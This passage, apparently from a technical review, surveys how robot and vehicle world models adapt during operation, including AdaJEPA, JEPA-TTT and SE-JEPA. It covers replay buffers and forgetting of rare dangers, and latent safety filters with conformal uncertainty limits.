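Engineers were updating models during operation long before neural world models existed. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to adaptive control, in which a controller adjusts itself to the machine it controls. A 1979 system called self-adapting IDCOM repeatedly re-estimated a simple model of a process and retuned its controller to match. Dyna, which the computer scientist Richard Sutton described in 1991, updates a model from real experience and uses it to improve the agent's behaviour. But updating a model doesn't guarantee adaptation. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) reports that a linear version of Dyna failed to adapt after a change, and that a neural version of an improved algorithm suffered from forgetting or interference.

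AdaJEPA applies the idea to a joint-embedding model and repeats five steps:

1. Plan a sequence of actions with the current model.
2. Execute the first block of actions and observe the result.
3. Add the new transition to a buffer that holds the five most recent ones.
4. Take one gradient step that reduces the prediction error on the buffer.
5. Plan again with the updated model.

For a buffer B, the loss in step 4 is

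L(B) = (1/|B|) Σᵢ ‖f(zᵢ, uᵢ) − sg(zᵢ₊₁)‖²

where zᵢ is the encoded observation, uᵢ the encoded action and f the predictor. The symbol sg stands for "stop-gradient", which means that the update treats the encoded outcome zᵢ₊₁ as a fixed target. This guards against collapse, because the system can't reduce its error by moving the target towards the prediction.

By default, AdaJEPA's gradient step changes only the last block of the predictor and the last stage of the encoder. The step adds 0.01 to 0.03 seconds to each round of planning on a data-centre processor. At the start of every episode, AdaJEPA restores the original weights and empties the buffer, so a bad update can't affect later episodes.

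In one set of tests, the researchers trained each model to push blocks of four shapes, then tested it on those and three others. Updating raised average success from 36% to 52% on the unfamiliar shapes, and it helped even more on the familiar ones, raising success from 51% to 81%. AdaJEPA therefore helps even without a change in the objects, because a model trained on several shapes compromises between them and a few updates can specialise it for the shape it is pushing. Updating also made up for a shortage of data. Models trained on 1,000 runs with a single shape succeeded in 61% of attempts with that shape when they updated, compared with 54% for frozen models trained on 64,000 runs with four shapes.

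In the tests of altered physics and new mazes, a planner pushes a simulated ball through a maze. The table gives success rates with a planner that samples action sequences.

| Condition | No updates | Updating the predictor's last block | Updating its first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original physics | 84.0% | 83.3% | 84.0% |
| One-fifth of the mass | 82.0% | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| 20 times the damping | 76.0% | 78.7% | 82.0% |
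| Mazes not seen in training | 49.3% | 55.3% | 70.7% |

Under altered mass and damping, updating the model raised success by 0.7 to 6 percentage points, depending on which block was updated. Results typically varied by about 3 points between repeated tests, so the smaller gains could be due to chance. The frozen model already performed well under the new physics, which left little room for improvement. It takes three recent frames as input, so it may infer some of the change from how the ball has been moving. In unfamiliar mazes, updating the predictor's first block raised success by 21 points. Wang, Bounou and colleagues suggest that this block is best placed to adjust predictions of how actions move the ball between new walls, because it is closest to the inputs.

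### When updates don't help

Soni and colleagues repeated many of these tests with the released AdaJEPA models and added new tests. They ran 250 episodes for each method in each condition.

| Condition | No updates | AdaJEPA, last block | AdaJEPA, first block | Sandwich-Residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square block, not seen in training | 22.4% | 40.0% | 44.4% | 39.2% |
| Blurred images | 50.4% | 69.2% | 82.8% | 72.8% |
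| Noisy images | 55.6% | 70.4% | 83.2% | 72.0% |
| Target marker turned red | 29.6% | 36.0% | 43.2% | 42.4% |
| Movable block turned red | 14.0% | 11.2% | 10.0% | 12.8% |
| Maze with 50 times the damping | 46.4% | 52.0% | 59.2% | 66.0% |
| Maze with one-fifth of the density | 90.0% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 88.4% |
| Average of all 21 conditions | 49.2% | 63.4% | 68.2% | 65.0% |

The average gains are substantial, and changing about 1% to 3% as many parameters achieves most of them. But no method helped when the movable block turned red. In training, the block was grey and the marker for its target position was green. Wang, Bounou and colleagues also found only modest gains when either object turned red, and they suggest that the model uses colour to tell the two apart.

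Updating may not fix this, partly because the loss function measures only how closely the predictor's output matches the encoder's. It doesn't compare the encoder's output with the real position of the block. If the encoder doesn't recognise the red block and leaves it out of the latent state, the predictor can still forecast that state accurately while the plan pushes nothing towards the target. Likewise, if an encoder represents an empty vase and a full one in the same way, updates to the predictor won't reveal which is on the table.

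Other tests have also produced mixed results. On the simulated arm that moves a cube, both versions of AdaJEPA scored about 58%, slightly below the frozen model. Pinon and colleagues tested AdaJEPA with two base models under four groups of changed conditions. On PushT, it did worse than the base model alone in all four groups, whichever base model it used. On a cube-moving task, it did better than one of the base models in all four groups. These results suggest that engineers should test, for each model and task, the claim by Wang, Bounou and colleagues that adaptation is safe when conditions match training.

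### JEPA-TTT keeps what it learns

If a car's brakes have worn out, a model that is reset to its original state before each trip has to relearn how they behave every time. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) carries updates over from one episode to the next. It changes only the parts of the model that encode actions and predict outcomes, and freezes the image encoder and a separate network that scores how well a predicted state fulfils the task. Each update draws 64 short sequences at random from a replay buffer that keeps growing, rather than using the latest five transitions.

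The researchers tested eight changes in four simulated tasks. One change rotated every movement command by 90 degrees. Another made a pushed block slide at right angles to its usual direction. Each change stayed the same for 500 episodes. By the end, the error in predictions of up to 25 simulation steps had fallen by 83% on average, with reductions ranging from 45% to 99%.

Planning also improved. On a scale from 0 to 1, average task progress rose from 0.267 with the frozen model to 0.678 at the best of ten checkpoints. Choosing the best checkpoint makes the gain look larger, but the average over all 500 episodes was still 0.571. The researchers modified AdaJEPA to work without a picture of the goal, and it scored 0.297. In most of these tasks, AdaJEPA could make only about ten updates per episode before discarding them.

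A separate experiment tested how much of the advantage came from keeping the updates. Two versions used the same learning rule and the same number of updates, but one returned to its original weights after every episode. The version that reset had a best average score of 0.289, compared with 0.729 for the version that kept its updates. The changes in this experiment were lasting, which favours keeping updates. If a floor is wet for only ten minutes, a model that keeps its updates may still apply them after the floor dries.

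Planning did not improve in proportion to prediction, which is another example of objective mismatch. When the pushed block moved in the wrong direction, prediction error fell by only 45%, but the score rose from 0.127 to 0.619. In one Reacher test, error fell by 77%, but the score reached 0.758, well below the 0.999 of a model trained from scratch on 3,000 episodes in the changed environment.

Continued updating can also lower performance when the environment has not changed. After 500 more episodes under the original physics, the best score improved from 0.268 to 0.360 on PushT but fell from nearly 1 to 0.952 on Reacher. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether a model that had adapted to new physics could still predict the original physics.

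Like a moving baseline, a model that keeps learning can hide gradual wear, because its prediction error may stay low as it adapts to the change. Engineers can guard against this by also tracking the errors of a frozen copy of the original model. LeMémoire already records the errors of a fixed predictor, but it uses them to infer current conditions rather than to raise an alarm.

### What the success rates leave out

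With the important exception of Kumar and colleagues' walking robot, most of this evidence comes from small simulated tasks in which a robot succeeds if it, or the object it moves, reaches a goal. A success rate doesn't measure what happens on the way. A run counts as a success even if a ball scrapes along several walls before reaching the end of a maze, but a delivery robot that did the same in a hospital corridor could hurt someone.

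An average success rate can also hide new failures. Suppose a frozen model succeeds in 50 of 100 runs and an updating model in 70. The updates may have fixed 20 failures and caused none, or fixed 40 and caused 20. Testers can distinguish these cases by starting both models from the same positions and counting the runs in which only the frozen model succeeds. They should then check how the updating model failed in those runs, since hitting someone's hand is worse than dropping a mug.

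The tests are also far too short to measure rare events. Even if an updating model completed all 250 episodes in one of Soni and colleagues' conditions without a serious failure, testers could conclude with 95% confidence only that such failures occur in fewer than about 1.2% of episodes. Running more of these episodes wouldn't measure the risk of a child running into the road or a table leg giving way, because the simulations don't include those events.

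An arm that runs one episode a minute needs more than eight hours to complete 500, and it may cause harm before its model has adapted. AdaJEPA starts learning after a single block of actions, but in some situations the danger comes during that first block.

### Why a local update can spoil other predictions

An update reduces the error on recent transitions, but it changes weights that the model also uses in other situations. Suppose a car's model predicts its turn rate in degrees per second as w × s + b, where s is the number of notches the steering is turned to the right. The model starts with the correct values, w = 10 and b = 0. Tyre wear then reduces every turn rate by 20%, so w should become 8 and b should stay at 0.

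The car happens to drive only gentle right-hand bends, with s = 1. The model predicts 10 and the car measures 8. At s = 1, the gradient is the same for w and b, so repeated updates lower both by the same amount until the error reaches zero at w = 9 and b = −1.

| Steering | True turn rate with worn tyres | Prediction before the updates | Prediction after the updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notch left | −8 | −10 | −10 |
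| Straight | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| One notch right | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| Two notches right | 16 | 20 | 17 |

The updated model's predictions are exact for the bends used in the update and better than before for sharper bends in the same direction. But they are no better for left-hand bends, and the model now wrongly predicts that the car will drift left on a straight road. Data from a single steering angle can't show whether w or b has changed. A real predictor has millions of weights, so far more combinations of weights can fit five similar transitions and still be wrong elsewhere.

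Williams, Goldfain and colleagues (2019), in *Locally Weighted Regression Pseudo-Rehearsal for Online Learning of Vehicle Dynamics*, used data from a physical one-fifth-scale car to measure how updating a model on recent driving can worsen its predictions for other driving. They updated a neural network over 100 slow clockwise laps of a track, using ordinary gradient steps on the last 10 to 20 seconds of driving. The average squared error on those laps was 0.36, compared with 0.79 for the original network. On anticlockwise laps from the same day, however, the final network's error was 0.97, compared with 0.67 for the original, a decline that monitoring only the clockwise laps would have missed.

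Williams and colleagues let the updated network control the car in a simulator. With the original network, the car completed all ten laps in every trial. With ordinary updates, it consistently failed after one lap, typically because the controller took a bend too fast and the car rolled over. Also training on a wider range of manoeuvres during updates prevented these crashes and reduced the average lap time from 34.8 to 32.0 seconds.

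AdaJEPA limits the damage by making one small update at a time and resetting after each episode. However, its buffer of five transitions covers even less of the robot's possible behaviour than 20 seconds of laps, and a planner may choose an action outside that range at the next step. Engineers can reduce the risk by keeping recordings of important manoeuvres, such as emergency braking and sharp turns in both directions, and rejecting any update that makes the model worse at predicting them. But a real change can make those recordings out of date. On an icy road, a correct update should make the model worse at predicting how the car braked on a dry road, unless the model has an input indicating whether the road is icy.

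## What an updating model should keep and forget

When a world model learns during operation, engineers have to decide which old recordings to keep training it on. A recording from before a change may be obsolete. For example, once a car's brakes have worn, a model trained on old braking data will predict stopping distances that are too short. But an old recording may also be the only record of a danger that will return. If a child ran into the road once last spring, deleting last spring's data because of the brakes would also remove the recording of the child.

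An updating model draws its training examples from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions. Once a situation has left the buffer, training on other situations can erase the model's ability to predict it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Williams and colleagues' model car developed a mild form of it during its clockwise laps.

### How long a rare event stays in the buffer

The simplest buffer is first-in, first-out. When it is full, each new transition replaces the oldest. Suppose that a buffer holds 100,000 transitions, that the robot records ten a second, and that a dangerous event occurs on average once per million steps. Each recording of the event stays for 100,000 steps, or 2.8 hours. The buffer contains no example whenever the last 100,000 steps were free of the event, which has probability

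(1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905

The event is therefore missing about 90% of the time. Once the last example is gone, it takes on average another million steps, or 28 hours of operation, for the next one to appear.

| Buffer size (transitions) | How long a recording stays | Share of time with no example |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 90% |
| 1 million | 28 hours | 37% |
| 3 million | 3.5 days | 5% |
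| 10 million | 11.6 days | 0.005% |

In the long run, about one training example in a million shows the event with any of these buffer sizes. The large buffer spreads those examples out, while the small one delivers them in short bursts separated by long gaps, during which the model can forget the event.

Storing a random sample of the robot's whole history doesn't help either. After ten million steps the event has happened about ten times, and each occurrence has a 1% chance of being in a random sample of 100,000 transitions. The chance that the sample includes none of them is 0.99¹⁰, which is again about 90%. A random sample will contain plenty of data from a whole winter, because a winter spans far more transitions than an event that lasts a tenth of a second.

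In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated parking agents on four layouts in turn (perpendicular, two diagonal angles and parallel) for 500,000 steps each. One agent had a buffer that held a million transitions and, once full, replaced the oldest first. It could still park in perpendicular spaces until about step 1.25 million, by which time new data had replaced half of its recordings of them. An agent that discarded its data after each update lost the skill as soon as the layout changed, as did Drama, which trains its policy inside a world model. The researchers suggest that the physics a world model learns may apply to every layout, while the policy remains specific to one.

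When the researchers mixed the four layouts throughout training, the agents did about as well on each layout as agents trained on it alone, so the networks were large enough for all four skills. The researchers also tried penalising changes to the weights that had mattered most for earlier layouts. For the agent that discarded its data, the penalty at best reduced the average drop in success on those layouts from 90 percentage points to 76.

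### When dropping old data helps

The opposite problem is a buffer full of data that are no longer true. Yang, whose change detector compares each prediction error with a moving average of recent ones, also tested what to do after the alarm. A simulated walker controlled by the third version of Dreamer learned to walk, and then either gravity doubled or its motors lost half their strength. Yang compared three responses:

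- Carry on training with the full buffer.
- Replace the part of the world model that predicts movement with an untrained one, but keep the encoder and the policy.
- Keep the whole model and cut the buffer from about 150,000 transitions to the latest 10,000, so that data from before the change soon disappear.

The table gives the average return, or total reward per episode, over three runs. The walker's return before the change was about 900.

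| Change | Frames since the change | Full buffer | New dynamics model | Old data dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | 0–30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| | All 90,000 | 260 | 351 | 414 |
| Motor strength halved | 0–30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| | 30,000–90,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |
| | All 90,000 | 173 | 354 | 404 |

With the full buffer, the walker never recovered. Even after 90,000 frames, most of the transitions in it would still show the old physics, so the model would be learning from contradictory examples. Dropping the old data worked better from the start. Replacing the dynamics model eventually worked about as well, but the walker did badly at first because the new model had to start from scratch. Yang argues that the encoder was worth keeping because the change affected how the body moved, not how the sensors represented it.

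In these comparisons, the response began at the exact moment of the change. Yang also ran the complete system, including its detector, under doubled gravity. The detector's delay of 200 to 1,000 frames did little harm, and between frames 30,000 and 90,000 the return was still about 203 points higher than with the full buffer.

The result reversed when gravity rose by only 50%. The walker with the full buffer recovered to a return of about 900, while the one that dropped its old data levelled off at about 716. Much of the old experience was still useful. Yang suggests that the strength of the alarm could determine how much data to delete, but did not test this.

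The experiment also favours forgetting because the new conditions were permanent. Gravity never returned to normal, so the walker never needed the data it had deleted. A delivery robot that deleted its dry-weather data on the first icy morning might need them again later that day. The deletion also takes no account of what the data contain, so it would remove a recording of a child on the pavement along with thousands of recordings of uneventful walking.

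### Keeping everything while the physics stays the same

By 2023, researchers had extended Dreamer to sequences of tasks in small simulated game worlds, mainly by comparing rules for which experiences to store. But a model can also retain the influence of all its data without storing any of them. To know the average of a million measurements, for example, one needs only their sum and their number. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, built a world model on this principle. A fixed function φ turns each state and action x into a long list of features, most of them zero, and the model predicts the change in state, y, as a weighted sum of those features. The weights W that best fit all past data are

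W = (A + I/λ)⁻¹ B, where A = Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ and B = Σ φ(xᵢ)yᵢᵀ

I is the identity matrix, and λ controls how strongly the formula penalizes large weights. The robot only has to store the running totals A and B, whose size doesn't grow with experience. To save time, the system recalculates only the weights for features that the latest transition activates. If a rare event activates features that ordinary operation doesn't, the weights for those features should therefore stay unchanged however long ordinary operation continues.

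The researchers tested the model on a simulated robot arm with six tasks arranged in a circle around it, such as opening a door and closing a tap. After the arm had practised each task in turn, its average success rate over all six was 72.9%. A neural world model trained only on the current task ended at 24.9%, and one with a limited store of past data ended at 61.8%. A third, which kept all its data and repeatedly retrained on them, reached 73.1% but needed much more computation.

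Liu and colleagues designed the test so that one set of physical rules covered all six tasks, on the grounds that real-world physics doesn't change. Gravity doesn't, but a car's braking weakens as its brakes wear. Suppose a car's totals cover 900 stops at 8 metres per second squared and 100 more after wear has halved the braking, and no feature represents wear. The best fit is the average, 7.6 metres per second squared. The model then predicts that the car will stop from 20 metres per second in 26 metres, but with worn brakes it needs 50. The researchers also proved, under certain assumptions, that the model's error approaches that of the best fixed model over time, but no fixed model of this kind can fit the brakes both before and after wear.

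*Knowledge Retention in Continual Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains the world model on synthetic examples of earlier tasks, so the real ones don't have to be stored. This method is also meant only for tasks that differ in their rewards but not in their physics.

### Separate memories for conditions that return

If conditions recur, a robot can keep a different predictor for each. Lin, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *SE-JEPA*, developed such a system for joint-embedding models. Like AdaJEPA, it makes quick corrections during each episode and discards them afterwards. But it also learns from the recorded episodes, in five steps:

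1. At the start of an episode, it measures the original model's error on the first few transitions. If the error is low, it treats the episode as familiar, plans with the original model and stores nothing.
2. Otherwise, it plans with whichever approved predictor has the lowest error so far, or with the original if that does better.
3. After the episode, it adds the recording to a group whose predictor fits it well enough. Each group has its own replay buffer.
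4. If no group fits, the recording goes on a waiting list. Three recordings that called for similar corrections form a new group with a new predictor.
5. It approves a predictor for planning once the predictor's error on three new episodes averages at most 90% of the original model's.

In a simulated pushing task with 14 recurring conditions (seven block shapes and seven visual conditions), the success rate rose from 65.3% in the first round to 75.5% in the fifth. Every round reused the same starting positions and goals, which may have contributed to the gain. But the system also outperformed AdaJEPA on new goals, by 15 to 17 percentage points for blocks that the original model was not trained on.

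It even helped with the red block, where AdaJEPA and the small added modules had failed, succeeding 47% of the time compared with 14% for both the frozen model and AdaJEPA. The separate predictors use the original encoder's output, so the encoder had probably kept some information about the red block.

Lin and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of carrying each episode's quick corrections over to the next. Success on 100 matched goals fell from 62% to 48%, as the system failed at 25 goals it had previously reached and reached only 11 it had previously missed. In another test, the robot practised with only an I-shaped block for 350 episodes.

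| Method | Success with the I-shaped block | Success with the other six shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Discard corrections after each episode | 47.3% | 81.9% |
| Carry corrections over | 38.0% | 33.8% |
| SE-JEPA | 76.7% | 81.8% |

Carrying the corrections over caused severe forgetting and didn't help with the block in use. JEPA-TTT did improve by keeping its updates, but it learned from a growing replay buffer, whereas each of these corrections came from a few transitions in one episode.

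This design suits rain or a regularly used tool better than a rare accident. Forming a group takes three similar episodes, so a danger that occurs once can't form one, and the waiting list holds only 40 episodes. The danger may not even reach the list, because the familiarity check covers only the start of an episode. If a drive begins normally and a child runs out ten minutes later, the system would classify the drive as familiar and not store it.

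*Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (Sun, 2026) instead tests a memory of how a place tends to change. In a simulated maze of concentric rings, the state of a gate in one ring matched that of the corresponding gate in the next ring 90% of the time. The memory kept a count of matches and mismatches throughout the maze. After 64 episodes, it predicted unseen gates with 89.8% accuracy, up from 56.4% with no experience and close to the maximum of 90%. Route corrections fell from 1.74 to 0.41 per episode. Accuracy was equally high for a pair of rings left out of training, where a memory of particular gates did not help.

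When Sun made the gates independent of each other, prediction stayed at chance no matter how much experience the memory had. The memory's estimates can also go out of date. If it has counted 900 matches in 1,000 observations and the true match rate then drops to 10%, its estimate would take about 1,000 more observations to fall to 50%. The maze was also much simpler than a street, since each gate was either open or closed and the agent never misread a gate it could see.

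### Rehearsing with generated experience

A generative world model can produce practice examples of old tasks, so the examples don't have to be stored. *Dream to Remember* uses this to keep a robot from forgetting earlier tasks. The robot's policy has fixed weights and turns random numbers into movements. A small steering network learns to choose numbers that lead to better movements. While this network learns a new task, a frozen world model generates rollouts of earlier tasks from their stored first images. Training penalises the network for steering differently in those rollouts than it did before.

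Over eight simulated tasks learned in sequence, average success rose from 63.7% to 74.8%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added weights reduced it to 11.7%. On another set of eight tasks, rehearsal from about 400 stored images worked as well (74.9% success) as rehearsal from about 59,000 images of complete runs (73.9%). Without rollouts generated from them, the 400 images gave only 36.4%. On a real arm that learned three tasks, success rose by 30 percentage points overall with rehearsal and by 15 points without it.

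The world model for the second set of tasks was poor. Policies that copied demonstrations the model regenerated succeeded about 20% of the time, compared with 75% for policies that copied the real ones. The model was still good enough for rehearsal, which only requires situations similar to those the robot will meet.

*Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that needs no stored images. Its model predicts both the video and the robot's movements, so it can generate a complete run from an instruction such as "make a sandwich with cheese". In the raw runs, the robot keeps moving aimlessly after finishing the task, and its commands gradually stop matching the video. The system therefore uses an AI model that can interpret images to cut each run where the task ends. It then simulates how the commands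 would move the robot and keeps the 20 runs out of 40 in which the simulated movement best matches the video.

Across four sets of ten simulated tasks, the final success rate averaged 92.7%, compared with 94.6% for replay of real recordings, 70.4% for replay of uncorrected generated runs and 12.5% with no replay. A real robot that learned to make five kinds of sandwich completed an average of 89.5% of the steps, compared with 91.8% for replay of real recordings and 28.5% with no replay.

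Fang and colleagues also found that forgetting can be hard to see. After learning one more task without replay, the model retained only 8% of its ability to work out the right movements from real video of an earlier task, but 78% of its ability to predict the video, by their measure of image quality. An engineer who checked only the generated videos could conclude that the robot still knew the task.

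Generated experience is a poor way to preserve rare dangers. With one example per task, a generated run worked better than a real one. The researchers attribute this to generated runs showing typical behaviour. With more examples, real recordings worked better because they were more varied. The system also discards any generated run that fails the task, so the model never rehearses a dropped knife or a collision. *Dream to Remember* doesn't filter its rehearsals this way, but it starts them from ordinary first images. If a child runs out in one drive in 10,000, even a perfect world model would need about 10,000 rollouts to produce one example.

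### Retained skill and retained safety

These studies measure retained performance, which, as in the tests of updating models, doesn't show whether the robot is still as safe as before. Suppose a parking system succeeds in 80 of 100 attempts and runs out of time in the other 20. After an update it still succeeds in 80, so its retained performance is 100%, but it now runs out of time in 15 and crashes in 5.

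Nolle and colleagues' simulator distinguished between crashes and running out of time, but they reported only success rates, so we don't know whether forgetting made their agents crash or merely stop short of the space. A study of retained safety would count crashes separately and include dangerous situations that the robot had not met for a long time.

### Whether to protect rare dangers from deletion

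The buffer arithmetic strongly supports exempting some recordings from deletion. Reserving 1% of a 100,000-transition buffer would protect 1,000 transitions and leave 99% of the space for other data. But the system needs a rule for selecting them. Collisions and emergency stops are easy to identify from a vehicle's sensor data, but near misses that the vehicle did not detect are harder to find. Selecting transitions that the model predicts badly would catch some dangerous events, along with many that are random but harmless.

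Protected recordings also make the event seem more common than it is. If they supply 1% of the training examples and the event occurs once per million steps, it appears in training 10,000 times too often, and the model may predict too often that a child will run out from behind a parked van. Engineers can correct this by giving these examples 1/10,000 of the usual weight when the model learns how often a child runs out, and full weight when it learns what happens after one does.

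Protected recordings can do more serious harm when the physics has changed. Suppose ten of them show a car braking for a child and stopping from 20 metres per second in 25 metres. The brakes then lose half their force, so the car needs 50 metres. New data soon correct the model's predictions for ordinary stops, but its only examples of braking for a child still show 25 metres. With a child 40 metres ahead, the model could predict a stop with 15 metres to spare, when the real car would reach the child at about 9 metres per second, or 32 kilometres per hour. If engineers had deleted the recordings, the model might have predicted the distance correctly from what it learned in ordinary stops.

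In this case only the car's movement in the recording is obsolete. The child's path doesn't depend much on the car's brakes, so engineers could keep it and use the updated model to recalculate the car's movement. This is harder for a skid, because the contact between tyre and road is the event itself. For skids, engineers could label each recording with the condition of the tyres and the road and give the model that information as an input, so that old and new examples no longer contradict each other. They can also move recordings from the replay buffer to an archive and bring them back if a mechanic replaces the brakes.

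A recording that is no longer fit for training can still be useful as a test. Its stopping distance is wrong now that the brakes are worn, but the car must still avoid the child. Engineers can recreate the scene with the car's current brakes and check after each update that it does.

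## Acting safely before the model has caught up

An updating model learns from an error only after it has happened. AdaJEPA, from Wang and colleagues, and Yang's system both learn this way, but they work in simulators, where a robot that falls can start again. On a road, good driving afterwards can't make up for a crash. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) calls irreparable errors catastrophes and notes that nearly all of learning theory assumes a learner can recover from any error.

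### The last safe moment

Adaptation prevents harm only if

t(detect) + t(update) < t(last)

where t(last) is the time between the first evidence of the change and the last moment at which some action still avoids the harm.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second approaches a stationary lorry. Its model, learned on dry roads, predicts that it can stop in 25 metres, so the planner starts braking 30 metres away. But the road is icy, so the car decelerates at only 2 metres per second squared and needs 100 metres to stop. It reaches the lorry 1.6 seconds after it starts braking. With ten readings a second, a CUSUM test with a threshold of 8 could raise the alarm after 0.5 seconds, and a gradient step like AdaJEPA's adds at most 0.03 seconds, so the model could be corrected before the crash.

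After the correction, the car has an accurate model of the road, but it still hits the lorry at about 60 kilometres per hour because it should have started braking 70 metres earlier. It passed that point 3.5 seconds before the first evidence of ice, so t(last) is −3.5 seconds and no method of updating is fast enough.

The car could detect the ice earlier by testing its brakes. If it braked hard for half a second while the lorry was still 150 metres away, it would have about 140 metres left and need 90 to stop. But it can't do this every few seconds in traffic. The car could also drive more slowly whenever ice is possible. At 39 kilometres per hour, it could stop within 30 metres on this ice, even without detecting it beforehand.

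### Latent safety filters

To act in time, a robot has to recognise states from which failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. A safety filter overrides a proposed action when it predicts that the action leads to an unsafe state. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) builds a safety filter on a world model's latent states to guard against failures that are hard to write as equations, such as spilling sweets from an open bag.

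They first labelled recorded images as safe or failed and trained a classifier to compute a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the latent state z shows a failure. The states with negative margins form the failure set. The safety value V(z) is the lowest margin the robot will reach from z if it does its best to avoid failure. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

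V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a)) }

Here f is the world model's predictor. The maximum selects the safest action, and the minimum keeps a later recovery from canceling out an earlier failure. The table applies the equation to a vase that a robot arm might knock over.

| State of the vase | Margin ℓ | Best state the arm can reach next | Safety value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 1 | Upright | 1 |
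| Tilted, but still recoverable | 0.4 | Upright | 0.4 |
| Toppling | 0.1 | Broken | −1 |
| Broken | −1 | Broken | −1 |

A toppling vase isn't broken yet, so its margin is positive, but its safety value is −1 because no action can save it. At each step, the filter predicts the state that the proposed action would lead to. If the safety value of that state is above a small threshold, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it switches to a fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest predicted safety value.

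A real latent space has too many states for a table, so Nakamura and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V on imagined rollouts. In a simulated task with blocks that could fall over, the network detected at step 14 that the blocks were bound to fall. The failure classifier flagged a failure only at step 28, when they were lying down.

They then trained a filter for a real arm on 1,300 recordings, including 150 in which the arm spilled sweets from a bag. Without the filter, a policy that lifted the bag by its closed end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, and in three of those it lost only one. A better policy performed equally well with and without the filter, so the filter wasn't blocking everything.

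The filter was trained only on red bags of Skittles. It still prevented spills from green and purple ones, but failed with two of three kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer and whose contents weigh different amounts. With one kind, it began to override the lift before the spill but still couldn't prevent the spill. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder recognised the new bags as bags, but that the predictor couldn't predict accurately how they would move.

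### When the model imagines an escape

Errors in the world model's predictions carry over into the safety value. If the training data contains no toppling vases, the model may predict that a toppling vase rocks back upright. The value of the toppling state then becomes min(0.1, 1) = 0.1 instead of −1, and a filter with a threshold of zero allows the arm to keep pushing. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example with a simulated car, where the training data contained no drives into a certain dangerous region. In the model's prediction of such a drive, the car jumped out of the region to a safe place.

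Errors can also make a filter too cautious. Nakamura and colleagues trained a model without any right turns, and it classified states as unrecoverable if only a right turn could keep the car safe.

Seo and colleagues' system, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar states as failures. It measures ensemble disagreement u for each predicted transition, after removing the part that the models attribute to randomness, and replaces the margin with

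ℓ̃(z, u) = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive scaling constant. The new margin is negative whenever u exceeds the limit ε. The Bellman equation carries this warning back to earlier states, so the robot can turn away before it reaches a situation that its model doesn't understand.

UNISafe sets the limit, ε, using conformal prediction, which uses held-out recordings to choose a threshold with a known error rate. Suppose engineers compute one disagreement score for each of 99 recordings and set ε to the 95th smallest. If a new recording comes from the same process, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so the chance that it exceeds ε is at most 5%. This limits false alarms in familiar conditions, but not how often the system misses an unfamiliar danger.

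In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran the task from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Succeeded safely | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Latent filter without uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| UNISafe, with randomness left in the uncertainty score | 54% | 18% | 28% |

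UNISafe prevented a third of the failures that remained with the ordinary filter, but left more runs unfinished. The last version avoided slightly more failures but often stopped the arm from doing anything useful. UNISafe also reduced failures on a real arm that pulled blocks from a Jenga tower, when the researchers replayed 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down.

This approach can fail when the models in the ensemble share an error. *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap* reports that, in a driving simulator, disagreement among the models in a planner's ensemble was no better than chance at flagging obstacles. It scored 0.52, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

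### Using the errors a robot has just observed

A filter can instead become more cautious when recent predictions have been wrong. This requires an error limit that adjusts during operation, and adaptive conformal inference provides one. The system keeps a list of past errors and sets its limit qₜ so that a share αₜ of them lie above it. After each step it updates the share:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + λ(α − missₜ)

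Here missₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the limit and 0 otherwise, α is the target share of misses, and λ sets how fast αₜ adjusts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.04, which tends to raise the limit, and a step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss.

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies this rule to the safety value. Its filter, ACoFi, compares the value it predicted for an action with the value it computes after the next observation, and requires a larger safety margin if its predictions have been too optimistic. But both values come from the same learned function, so if that function wrongly rates a skid as harmless, they can agree while the car slides towards a wall.

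Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, apply the rule to the world model's own prediction error. At each step, their filter measures the distance between the latent state that the model predicted and the one that the encoder computes from the new observation. Adaptive conformal inference turns recent distances into a radius q, which the system caps at a maximum set in advance. The filter then looks for the worst safety value within that radius of the next predicted state ẑ:

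V̄(ẑ) = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

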